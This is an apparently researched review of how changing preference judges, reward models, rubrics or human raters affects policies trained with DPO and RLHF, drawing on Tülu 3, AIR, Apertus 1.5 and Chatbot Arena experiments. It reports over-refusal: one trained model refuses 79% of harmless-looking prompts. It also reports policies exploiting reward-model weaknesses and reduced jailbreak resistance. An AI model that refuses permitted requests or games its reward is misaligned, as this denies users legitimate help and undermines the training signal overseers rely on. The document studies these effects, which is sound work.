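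GPT-4, the most capable judge, produced the lowest score. Tao and Li conclude that a small judge trained for the task can beat a much stronger one that relies on a prompt. Unlike GPT-4, the small judges had learned what this dataset's raters liked. If the evaluating reward model learned from similar raters, it would favor the small judges. The labels also could affect the policy twice, because Tao and Li fine-tuned it on the chosen responses before running DPO.

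### How small a difference the tests can detect

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. If a policy would win 20% of the time over an endless supply of such prompts, its measured win rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{805}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the measured rate would land between 17.2% and 22.8%. All five of Tülu 3's scores, from 18.6 to 21.5, fall within that interval. (The evaluator can award part of a win, so the real error is probably a bit smaller.)

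The difference between two policies' results includes the error in each. If those errors are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points. But both policies answer the same prompts, so their errors are partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and the 2.9-point gap between Llama 405B and Llama 70B is about two standard errors.

The common threshold of two standard errors is too lenient here because this gap is the largest of the ten pairwise gaps among five judges, and the largest of ten will usually be big. If the five policies were equally good, the best and worst would still differ by an average of 2.3 points at that correlation, or 3.3 points if their errors were unrelated, so the observed 2.9 is unremarkable. Detecting a true difference of one point at two standard errors would take about 6,400 AlpacaEval prompts.

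Averaging over twelve tests reduces the noise, but the remaining noise could still explain the 0.7-point range in the judge test. Suppose each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, which is too high for the largest tests and too low for HumanEval with its 164 problems. The average then has an error of about 0.4 points, and the averages of five equally good policies would typically span about one point. Because the policies answer the same questions, that span might shrink to about 0.7 points.

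Even with identical labels, two training runs give slightly different policies if the random seed changes, because the seed determines things like the order of the training pairs. When an experimenter rebuilds the pairs, the random draw of rejected responses adds more variation. Lambert and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both report a single score per judge on each test, with no repeated runs, so neither comparison measures this variation.

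*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), which used DPO to train models to score legal answers, gives some idea of how much results vary between seeds. In one setup, the run with one seed was right on 60.7% of 280 test pairs, while the mean over three seeds was 61.9%, so the other two runs must have averaged 62.5%, or 1.8 points higher than the first. This is only a rough guide because the task is quite different from AlpacaEval. If seeds added a standard deviation of one point to each AlpacaEval score, the standard error of a difference would rise from 1.4 to 2.0 points, and adding prompts would not reduce the part that comes from the seeds.

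The two large gaps in Geng and colleagues' experiment are better supported, and both are probably real. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 60 has a standard error of at most 1.7 points. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the two policies' errors are unrelated, the 4.7-point gap is about two standard errors of the difference. The AlpacaEval gap is 2.6 standard errors on the same assumption. A second seed for each judge would still provide much stronger evidence.

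### Why the judges look interchangeable

Training on different labels can evidently produce nearly identical averages. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and the size rule disagreed on almost one pair in five, yet the averages were only half a point apart. In other cases, the averages may be similar because the judges give nearly the same labels. If so, the flip rate should be low, and policies should move further apart as it rises.

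Another possibility is that UltraFeedback's responses, which mix GPT-4's answers with those of small 2023 models, differ so much in quality that any competent judge can rank them. If so, judges should differ more on closely matched responses. Results from *JudgeProfile*, a September 2026 study of how judges differ, are consistent with this. The study gives each judge two scores on each benchmark. On JudgeBench, which consists of difficult pairs with an objectively correct answer, Kimi-K3 leads the older Llama-4-Scout by 33.8 points on one score and 13.0 on the other. On UltraFeedback, it leads by only 2.4 and 2.9.

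Kimi-K3 and two other current judges score between 78% and 81% on UltraFeedback. Two judges that each match a set of reference labels on 80% of pairs could agree with each other on every pair or disagree on as many as 40%, so equal scores leave the flip rate between them largely unknown.

Tao and Li also found that their judges were least certain or consistent when the two responses were close in quality. Such pairs may be common. In a preference dataset with responses scored from 0 to 9, *AIR* (2025) found that gaps of 0 and 1 were the most frequent. Tülu 3's pairing rule widens the gaps somewhat by always taking the top-rated response, but it can't create large gaps where the four responses are about equally good.

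Geng and colleagues have related evidence that a larger quality gap stops helping after a certain point. They had GPT-4o rate response quality on a five-point scale for their 21 datasets of paired Qwen responses. The policy's average score rose with the gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. If the same holds when the judge changes, any judge whose labels keep the mean gap above this level should give about the same average score, even with a fairly high flip rate. The choice of judge would start to matter on pools with smaller gaps, where a few more wrong labels could lower the mean gap below the threshold.

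The small amount of data might also hide differences between the policies. Ten thousand prompts is about a sixth of UltraFeedback, and a short training run may not change a policy enough to reveal the effect of its judge. If so, relabeling the whole dataset should make the five policies differ more. Geng and colleagues used a larger pool and did find larger gaps on single tests, with a policy that moved far from its starting point. But the two experiments also differ in their judges, responses and pairing, so the comparison is only suggestive.

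Finally, the tests may not measure the traits that depend on the choice of judge. Most of the twelve scores in the Tülu 3 comparison come from questions with a fixed correct answer, and a policy can become wordier or more flattering without solving more or fewer algebra problems. If so, policies trained with different judges should differ on direct measures of style and conduct, even where their benchmark averages agree. The extra 200 characters per answer are a small example of such a difference.

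Safety is a more serious concern. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), the average score of the policy trained with the size rule fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the 3-billion Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion one, so the rule rewarded the wrong behavior. A judge that read the responses might have reversed some of those pairs, although none of GPT-4o's four ratings was for harmlessness. Geng and colleagues didn't run the safety tests on the policy trained with GPT-4o's labels, so the comparison that could have shown the clearest difference between the two judges is missing.

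Averages can hide disagreement between evaluators in the same way. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) used two OpenAI models to evaluate a policy on UltraFeedback prompts, and they gave it win rates of 62.28% and 62.21%. Cohen's kappa for their verdicts on individual prompts was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ignoring ties, this means they disagreed on about 18% of prompts. Using an evaluator from the same model family as the judge is another problem. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) trained a coding model on GPT-3.5's ratings and measured smaller gains with GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator than with GPT-3.5.

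The explanations are compatible, and the Tülu 3 result alone can't distinguish between them. Geng and colleagues' experiment supports the last one most, because two sets of labels with almost equal averages produced policies that differed in truthfulness scores and response length.

### Checking newer judges by agreement

All five of Tülu 3's judges date from 2024, and stronger models have since replaced them. Recent work often compares judges without retraining a policy on each one's labels, and this takes much less compute. The legal study by Franzone and colleagues is a careful example.

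Franzone and colleagues took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave four language models six versions of each. In three versions, the accompanying legal passages contained the answer, and in the other three they did not. The main judge, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled all 2,400 responses. It recorded whether the model had tried to answer or had declined, and rated the attempted answers on faithfulness to the passages, correctness and completeness. A fixed rule turned these labels into preference pairs. When the passages contained the answer, the rule compared two responses on each quality in that order and stopped at the first difference. When they didn't, it ranked declining above answering. Dropping ties left 1,220 pairs.

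Three more judges (Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 120B) then labeled the same responses. Rebuilding the preferences from their labels kept the direction of 1,119 pairs (91.7%) and reversed 15 (1.2%). The remaining 86 presumably became ties.

These figures for the whole dataset are reassuring partly because most of the pairs were easy to judge. In 957 of them, the winner depended only on whether a model had answered or declined, and the judges agreed on that 99.9% of the time. The new labels preserved 99.8% of these pairs, or about 955. By subtraction, they preserved only about 164 (62%) of the 263 pairs that depended on faithfulness, correctness or completeness.

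Faithfulness was the hardest quality to agree on. Any two judges gave the same label 84.3% of the time, but 86% of the labels were "fully supported", so chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges filled:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.843 - 0.747}{1 - 0.747} \approx 0.38$$

A different judge would therefore hardly change what a policy learns about when to decline, but it could change what the policy learns about staying faithful to a source. Retraining on the other judges' labels would show whether it does.

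Agreement between judges also doesn't rule out a problem they all share. When the passages lacked the answer, the preferred refusals averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers averaged 104, so a policy can learn from these pairs to be brief even when four judges agree on them perfectly.

Current judges also disagree about faithfulness in other settings. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared several judges with human ratings of how faithful generated texts were to their input data. On 108 examples held back from prompt tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol at its high reasoning setting reached a weighted kappa of about 0.74, while DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview reached 0.35, even though the researchers had used DeepSeek to refine the prompt. Swapping these two judges on a pool where faithfulness often decides the winner would be a much harder test than Tülu 3's.

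*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses three sizes of GPT-5, all recent judges, to label preferences for training, but it isn't a relabeling ablation. It uses online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses as it learns, so the judges soon label different responses.

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to how well its labels will train a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* compared candidate judges on RewardBench 2, which tests how well judges pick the better response, and found that the language models scored about the same. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model, scored higher than any of them. But using its scores as labels in early experiments made the trained policies significantly worse, and the developers went back to a language-model judge.

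## Swapping reward models, rubrics and scoring rules when pairs are rebuilt

The DPO loss doesn't use a judge's scores, but when pairs are rebuilt, those scores determine which responses enter training. Replacing the reward model, rewording the rubric (the written instructions a judge scores by) or computing the score differently can therefore change the training texts.

### How scores become pairs

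The simplest rule, which *ActiveUltraFeedback* calls MaxMin, takes the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It uses only the order of the scores, so a harsh judge and a generous judge that rank the responses alike produce the same pair. A threshold rule also uses the score values, so the same two judges could produce different datasets.

Ties can also lead two judges to produce different datasets, even if they agree on every clear case. A language model that rates responses in whole numbers from 0 to 9 will often give two of them the same score. If the experimenter drops ties, prompts whose responses get similar ratings supply fewer pairs. A reward model's scores have many decimals and almost never tie, so those prompts still supply pairs, some of them based on meaningless differences.

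Choosing extremes also widens the contrast within each pair. Suppose the scores for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and some feature of the text, such as length, rises linearly with the score. If the feature $f$ also has a standard deviation of 1 and its correlation with the score $s$ is $\rho$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[f(y_w) - f(y_l)] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]$$

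The table applies this to a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length.

| Pairing rule | Average score gap | Average length gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses picked at random | 1.13 | 0.34 |
| Best of four against a random other | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| Best against worst of four | 2.06 | 0.62 |
| Best against worst of 24 | 3.90 | 1.17 |

The same mild bias toward length produces a length gap more than three times as large when the judge picks the best and worst of 24 responses as when it labels a random pair. The gap in real quality grows by the same factor, so a model trained on these pairs learns both the judge's good preferences and its bad ones more strongly.

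Real scores can be far from normally distributed. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss universities. Twenty-four models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, answered each prompt. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rated every answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and applying MaxMin to the average ratings produced 245,898 pairs. In these pairs, 86.5% of the chosen responses scored at least 4.9 and 96.7% of the rejected ones scored below 2.

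So many answers score near the maximum that tiny differences often decide which one becomes the chosen text. The project can measure these differences because it averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A new judge would probably pick a different winner on many prompts, but the contrast between an excellent answer and a terrible one would stay much the same. Three weak models supplied 73% of the rejected responses.

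The judge could have more effect on whose style the policy learns. Qwen models make up half the pool and wrote 76% of the chosen responses. The judge itself wrote 21.6% of them, while the larger Qwen3.5 model wrote 16.2% despite a slightly higher average score. Xu, Turki and colleagues say they cannot rule out self-preference. A good test would be to retrain a policy on this pool using a judge from another model family, which they did not do.

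### Changing the prompt, the score or the judge

The 2025 study *AIR* retrained the policy while changing one ingredient of the data at a time. The policy started as the supervised fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Seventeen open models, including the starting model, supplied the responses, and the main runs used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations shared by users. For the judge comparisons, each judge scored four responses per prompt. Every run then trained on 30,000 pairs with DPO for one pass over the data, with the same learning rate and $\beta$.

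One comparison used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and a prompted language model, Llama-3.1-70B, as preference judges. Skywork led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time with 94.3% accuracy at picking the better response, while Llama ranked 40th with 84.0%. The policy trained on Llama's preference labels still scored higher on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

*AIR* also gave the same judge six different prompts. The shortest asked it to score one response at a time. With the other five, the judge saw two responses together, in both orders, and the researchers averaged the scores. Some of these five added a general scoring guide, a request to explain the verdict, or a list of yes-or-no questions written for the task. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The starting model averaged 34.03 on the same five benchmarks.

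| Prompt | Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Qwen2.5-72B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One response, score only | 43.45 | 43.42 |
| Two responses, scores only | 41.47 | 41.27 |
| Two responses, scoring guide | 41.30 | 41.79 |
| Two responses, explanation | 41.75 | 41.90 |
| Two responses, guide and explanation | 41.23 | 41.04 |
| Two responses, task-specific questions | 40.33 | 40.81 |

(The paper prints 40.04 for Qwen with a guide and explanation, but the five scores behind that entry average 41.04.)

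Changing the prompt moved the average by up to 3.1 points with Llama as the judge and 2.6 with Qwen, while changing the judge and keeping the prompt moved it by at most 0.5. The runs share a starting model, a response pool and a set of tests, so it is fair to conclude that the prompt mattered more here than the choice between two similar-sized language models.

The result for the best and worst prompts is unlikely to be luck, even though *AIR* gives only one score per condition. The shortest prompt also ranked first, and the task-specific questions last, when the researchers generated responses to UltraFeedback's prompts and repeated the test. If all six prompts were equally good, the same two would rank first and last in all three experiments about one time in 900. The order of the middle four changed and probably means little.

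The averages are again nearly equal, but scores on the individual tests differ. With the shortest prompt, the policy trained on Qwen's scores did 3.4 points better on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests. It did almost 4 points worse on MT-Bench, a test of 80 conversations, after rescaling to 100, so the two gaps nearly cancel in the average.

A third comparison kept the judge and the shortest prompt but changed how the researchers obtained each score. They took the judge's most probable rating (greedy decoding), averaged five randomly sampled ratings, or averaged all ratings from 0 to 9 weighted by their probabilities. Greedy decoding beat averaging five samples by 1.9 points and beat probability weighting by 1.4. Changing the scoring method therefore mattered about as much as replacing the judge with Skywork.

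Averaging did worse, which is odd because it normally makes a measurement more reliable. *AIR* suggests that greedy decoding avoids the noise of random sampling. The handling of ties could also explain the result. Only the winning method always gives whole numbers. Averaging two orders produces half points, averaging five ratings produces fifths, and probability weighting and Skywork give many decimals. If the researchers dropped ties, whole-number scoring kept only pairs at least one full point apart, while the other methods also kept pairs with nearly equal scores. The paper doesn't state the exact pairing rule for these comparisons. Retraining with the same minimum gap for every method would distinguish between the two explanations.

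The study's tests of pair selection make this explanation plausible. Policies trained on pairs whose scores differed by two or three points averaged 1.29 points higher than those trained on pairs one point apart. Policies trained on pairs at least four points apart did worst, averaging 5.42 points below the two-to-three-point group. The quality of the chosen response had a larger effect. With the mix of gaps held fixed, policies trained on chosen responses scoring 8 or 9 averaged 9.35 points higher than those trained on chosen responses scoring 6 or less. If the pairing rule depends on the judge's scores, a new judge can change both the score gaps and the quality of the chosen responses at once.

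The poor result for wide gaps seems to conflict with the Apertus recipe, where the average gap is 3.77 out of 4. Xu, Turki and colleagues adopted MaxMin because earlier comparisons had favored it. Both findings may hold, since nearly all of the chosen responses in Apertus are excellent, while a wide gap in AIR's pool guarantees only that the rejected response is poor. The pools, scales and policies also differ, and neither project tested the other's selection rule on its own data.

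Changing the judge can also change whether the policy's own responses are chosen or rejected. *AIR* built three datasets in which half of the responses came from the starting model and half from other models. The trained policy averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks when either source could supply the chosen response, and 23.4 when the starting model always supplied it. When the starting model always supplied the rejected response, the policy averaged 15.9, slightly below the starting model's own 16.9. No ordinary judge would reject the starting model's responses every time, but one that dislikes their style would reject them more often, which would shift the data in the same harmful direction.

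### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine reward models on the same responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all 128,000. Each reward model's top-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one. For the rejected response, the researchers drew a rank at random for each prompt and used it for every reward model. If the draw gave tenth place, for example, each reward model's dataset used the response that model had ranked tenth.

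The reward models share the same random draw, so two models that ranked the responses identically would produce identical pairs. All differences between the datasets therefore come from the reward models, but these differences include different texts as well as reversed preferences.

The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset with DPO and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. They collected 12,190 votes in six days. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to calculate scores from wins and losses. The starting model scored 1178, and each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 8 to 10 points.

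| Reward model that chose the pairs | Parameters | Arena score of the trained policy | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70 billion | 1216 | +38 |
| Athene | 8 billion | 1209 | +31 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 1204 | +26 |
| OffsetBias | 8 billion | 1200 | +22 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 1189 | +11 |
| Skywork (built on Llama) | 8 billion | 1176 | −2 |
| Skywork (built on Gemma) | 27 billion | 1173 | −5 |
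| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 1173 | −5 |
| Nemotron | 340 billion | 1172 | −6 |

The best trained policy scored 44 points above the worst, which on the usual Arena scale means that people would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time. Their intervals are far apart, so voting noise can't explain the difference. But the intervals don't cover variation between training runs, and Frick and colleagues trained only one policy per reward model. Four of the nine policies clearly beat the starting model, and another four scored slightly below it.

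Larger reward models did not reliably give better policies. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron came last, and the 7-billion InternLM2 model beat the 20-billion version by 31 points. Both Athene models did well. Frick and several coauthors had also worked on Athene, but voters saw model names only after voting.

RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the Arena results. One reason may be that the team picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores varied too little for a positive correlation to appear. But Skywork models have now done poorly in three projects. The 27-billion-parameter version produced a policy no better than its starting point here, a later release of it lost to Llama-3.1-70B in AIR, and ActiveUltraFeedback dropped a newer Skywork model after early training runs.

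Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, PPE, to predict these outcomes better. Its best single predictor was accuracy on 16,038 pairs labeled by Arena users, and they report a correlation of 0.77 between this accuracy and the trained policies' scores. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The benchmark's labels also come from the same website as the final votes, so it may predict results elsewhere less well.

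The researchers also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. The pairing rule makes such weaknesses easy to exploit, because picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses favors any response that the reward model overrates.

### From PairRM to ArmoRM

The largest reported gains from swapping reward models come from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduces a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. For one set of experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model called PairRM picked the best and the worst. In July 2024, Meng, Xia and Chen released a second version of the data, in which a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, picked the responses.

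The paper does not explicitly state whether ArmoRM scored the same five responses. It describes the update as "primarily" a change of reward model and attributes the improvement to the new ranking, which suggests that the responses stayed the same. Comparing the texts in the two releases would show whether they did.

The results for ordinary DPO were as follows.

| Test | Before training | PairRM | ArmoRM |
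|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 26.0 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 22.3 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 68.7 | 49.8 | 54.5 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 66.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

A gain of 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 is too large to be explained by sampling noise from the test's 805 prompts. Meng and colleagues also trained policies with eight other methods on both versions, and all eight improved on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation. These results don't rule out a difference in the responses, since every method used the same two datasets. SimPO gained 9.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, but its $\beta$ also rose to 10, from the 2.0 to 2.5 that had worked best before, so that gain can't all be attributed to the change of reward model.

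The average over the six knowledge and reasoning tests, which include TruthfulQA and GSM8K, changed by only half a point. The DPO policy's TruthfulQA score fell by 2.7 points, while its math score regained part of what it had lost with the PairRM data.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) changed the judge but kept the responses fixed. It compared ArmoRM with RewardAgent, which combines a reward model's preferences with checks on whether a response is correct. Each judge picked the best and worst of UltraFeedback's four stored responses to each prompt, and DPO trained the same 7-billion-parameter starting model on each set of pairs. RewardAgent's pairs generally produced the better policy, especially on factual questions and instruction following.

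Both the judge and the correctness check differ here, so the result is stronger evidence for the combined system than for any one part. RewardAgent's data also consistently beat the original GPT-4 data. If that baseline used the standard binarized pairs, in which the rejected response is picked at random, then the pairing rule changed along with the judge, and some of the gain may come from always rejecting the worst response.

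### Why the size of these effects depends on the test

The average scores of policies trained with AIR's six prompts spanned 3.1 points, against 0.7 for the five judges in Tülu 3. These spans don't show how much prompts matter relative to judges, because the averages come from different kinds of tests. Most of Tülu 3's tests have fixed correct answers, while three of AIR's five have a language model grade open-ended responses. On the Eurus suite, which consists mainly of coding, math and reasoning problems, AIR's six policies also spanned 0.7 points. MT-Bench, which has 80 conversations, contributes 1.2 of the 3.1 points.

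Evaluators can disagree even about the same reward model. In the human vote, the policy trained on ArmoRM's choices scored 11 points above its starting model, which amounts to winning about 52% of the time. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, with GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator, training on ArmoRM's choices raised the policy's win rate (without the length correction) against a fixed opponent from 25.3% to 47.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that increase implies that the trained policy would beat its starting model about 73% of the time.

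The experiments also differ in ways that favor the larger figure. Meng and colleagues started from an older Llama model with more room to improve, and they always used the worst response as the rejected one, while Frick and colleagues used one of random rank. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a gain on AlpacaEval 2 predicts what people will prefer. Scoring both sets of policies with both evaluators would show how much of the difference comes from using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

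### Choosing a judge or rubric without retraining

Xu, Turki and colleagues chose one of their judges by scoring labels alone. This judge was for the second stage of Apertus 1.5's preference training, which uses online DPO and therefore requires new responses to be scored quickly. The team wanted a judge that needed less compute, and a shorter rubric.

Their case for the shorter rubric starts from correlations. Across 6.2 million scored responses, the ratings for the four aspects had pairwise correlations between 0.838 and 0.916. If two sets of scores are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, they put a random pair of responses in opposite orders with probability

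$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

That gives flip rates of 13% to 18% for changing from one aspect to another. These rates are rough because the ratings cluster at both ends of the scale. Few of those flips would affect MaxMin pairs from a wide pool, since an answer that scores nearly 5 for helpfulness will seldom score 1 for honesty.

Much of the correlation comes from the range of quality among the models. The weakest model in the pool averaged 1.6 and the strongest 4.7, and a model that writes nonsense does badly on all four aspects. Xu, Turki and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each prompt and each model, using responses from the 30 models in ActiveUltraFeedback's pool, and the correlations fell from between 0.749 and 0.849 to between 0.641 and 0.748. By the same formula, the lower range implies flip rates of 23% to 28%. These rates are more relevant when all the responses come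 from one model, as in online DPO, where a change of rubric that hardly matters in a mixed pool could reverse about a quarter of random pairs.

The scales also agree partly because their rubrics overlap in wording. The helpfulness scale reserves its lowest ratings for incorrect answers, the honesty scale gives its highest rating to answers that are correct and confident or that are precise about their own errors, and the truthfulness scale also measures accuracy. High correlations among the four scales are therefore little evidence about how a rubric for brevity or harmlessness would rate the same answers.

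The researchers then tested each aspect on three benchmarks of labeled pairs. Helpfulness and truthfulness had almost the same average accuracy, 77.6% and 77.8%. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge prefers a better answer to a more attractively styled one, truthfulness scored 80.4% and helpfulness only 67.9%. Although the two aspects are highly correlated, using one instead of the other would lead to rather different choices of response where style and accuracy conflict. The team kept helpfulness, partly because truthfulness was the least representative of the four.

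With that rubric fixed, the newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model scored higher than the 235-billion model on all three benchmarks. It reached 80.9% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which makes up for most of the weakness of the helpfulness rubric. A third model, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 10.6 points below the largest model on RewardBench 2, mainly because it did poorly on questions with several equally good answers. These benchmarks are useful checks on the labels, but the team did not train a policy with each judge or each aspect. The Skywork results show how far benchmark scores and policy training results can diverge.

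Preference training raised the overall average of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 model from 49.3 to 54.8, but it also raised the model's refusal rate from 7.6% to 79.0% on a set of prompts that mostly look harmful but are harmless. The judge's label accuracy gave no sign of this problem, since it had scored 93.7% on RM-Bench's safety pairs. The judge may not be the cause, because 11% of the training prompts concerned safety and could have taught the policy to refuse too often under any judge.

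## Swapping human raters for AI judges

Language models became preference judges largely because human raters are expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, at 2023 prices, comparing two summaries costs about 67 cents with a person and 6 cents with GPT-4. A relabeling ablation can test whether the cheaper labels produce the same policy. Two of the main tests date from 2023 and used judges far weaker than current models.

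### People and PaLM 2 on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues at Google compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using three existing sets of human preferences. One contains about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The other two are parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each with more than 40,000 pairs of assistant replies. Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in one part and the safer reply in the other.

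PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model from 2023, then labeled the same pairs. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the human labels and one on PaLM 2's, and used each to train a policy by reinforcement learning. This is a strict relabeling, although the policy learns from the labels through a reward model instead of DPO.

The labels also differ in form, since human raters pick one response while PaLM 2 gives each a probability, such as 0.6 and 0.4. For summaries, the two reward models also started from different checkpoints, but this changed their accuracy by only about a point.

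New human raters ranked the policies' answers, with no ties allowed. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first policy won, before and after correcting for length.

| Contest | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-labeled policy against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human-labeled policy against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
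| AI-labeled policy against human-labeled policy | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The correction matters because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, averaging 164 characters (AI labels) and 161 (human labels) against 132. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}\right)$$

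and read off the win rate at a ratio of 1. More than half of the summary policies' lead over the starting model disappears, by about the same amount for both. The method assumes that this simple curve captures how length affects the raters.

The near-ties occurred even though the human and AI labels often differed. In samples of the data, PaLM 2 agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs and 69.1% of helpful-dialogue pairs. The summary sample included only pairs on which the human rater had been confident, so agreement across all the summary pairs was probably lower.

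The policies did differ on harmless dialogue. The evaluators judged 64% of the starting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the one trained on AI labels. Correcting for length widened the gap between the two trained policies slightly, to 78% against 91%.

The reason the AI labels did better here is not obvious, since the reward model trained on them was slightly worse at predicting held-out human choices (69.7% correct against 72.1%). One possible reason is that PaLM 2 chose more consistently when both replies were safe or both were harmful, cases where the original raters still had to pick the safer one. A policy can also raise its harmless rate by refusing more requests, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how useful the harmless replies were.

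### Agreement with people is a poor guide

Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with the smallest version of PaLM 2 as the judge. Its choices matched human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs, and when the researchers reversed the order of the two summaries, it picked the same position again 56% of the time. Yet the policy trained on its preferences beat the starting model in 68% of contests, or 59% at equal length, the same as the large judge's length-corrected figure.

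The use of probabilities as labels may explain this. If a label gives $y_1$ a probability of $p$, and the reward model scores $y_1$ higher than $y_2$ by $\Delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is

$$\sigma(\Delta) - p$$

Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders of the two summaries, so a judge that gives 80% to whichever summary comes first ends up with $p = 0.5$. Training on that label only pulls the two summaries' scores together, and has no effect if they are already equal. If the judge had to name a winner, the label for the same pair would be effectively random.

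Rewording the large judge's prompt had more effect than replacing human raters with a model. Lee and colleagues compared a short prompt with a detailed one that also asked for an explanation. The short prompt's labels agreed with human labels on 76.1% of pairs, and the detailed prompt's labels agreed on 78.0%. Evaluators preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length. However, the short prompt's reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately, at 77.9% against 74.2%. These results come from single training runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

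### Training longer against people and against GPT-4

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI judges could stand in for people while researchers develop training methods. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 instructions and had it write pairs of responses to another 10,000. Crowdworkers and two kinds of AI judge labeled pairs of these on-policy responses.

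The simpler judge was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. The other judge simulated a crowd by using 13 combinations of models and prompts and then reversing 25% of the labels at random.

Dubois and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a policy. Crowdworkers then compared each policy's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 test instructions.

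| Source of the labels | Win rate with human evaluators |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
| Simulated crowd with 25% reversed | 43% |
| No preference training | 44% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gap between crowdworkers and GPT-4 is therefore about two standard errors if the errors are unrelated. The evaluators apparently came from the same small pool of crowdworkers as the labelers, which would favor the human-labeled policy. The simulated crowd's labels gave no gain, although other policies trained on them improved when AI judges evaluated the results.

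The labels also affected how long training remained useful. A reward model imitates its judge imperfectly, and a policy that pushes the reward high enough starts to exploit the model's mistakes. Dubois and colleagues measured win rates as reinforcement learning continued and as they picked the highest-scoring response from ever larger sets of candidates. With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. Labels from the simulated crowd produced the same pattern, but with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall.

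People might not have kept preferring the GPT-4-labeled policy as training went on. In each of these comparisons, the same kind of judge supplied the labels and evaluated the policy, so GPT-4 was grading a policy trained on its own preferences. Human ratings of that policy at several points in training would show whether people kept preferring it.

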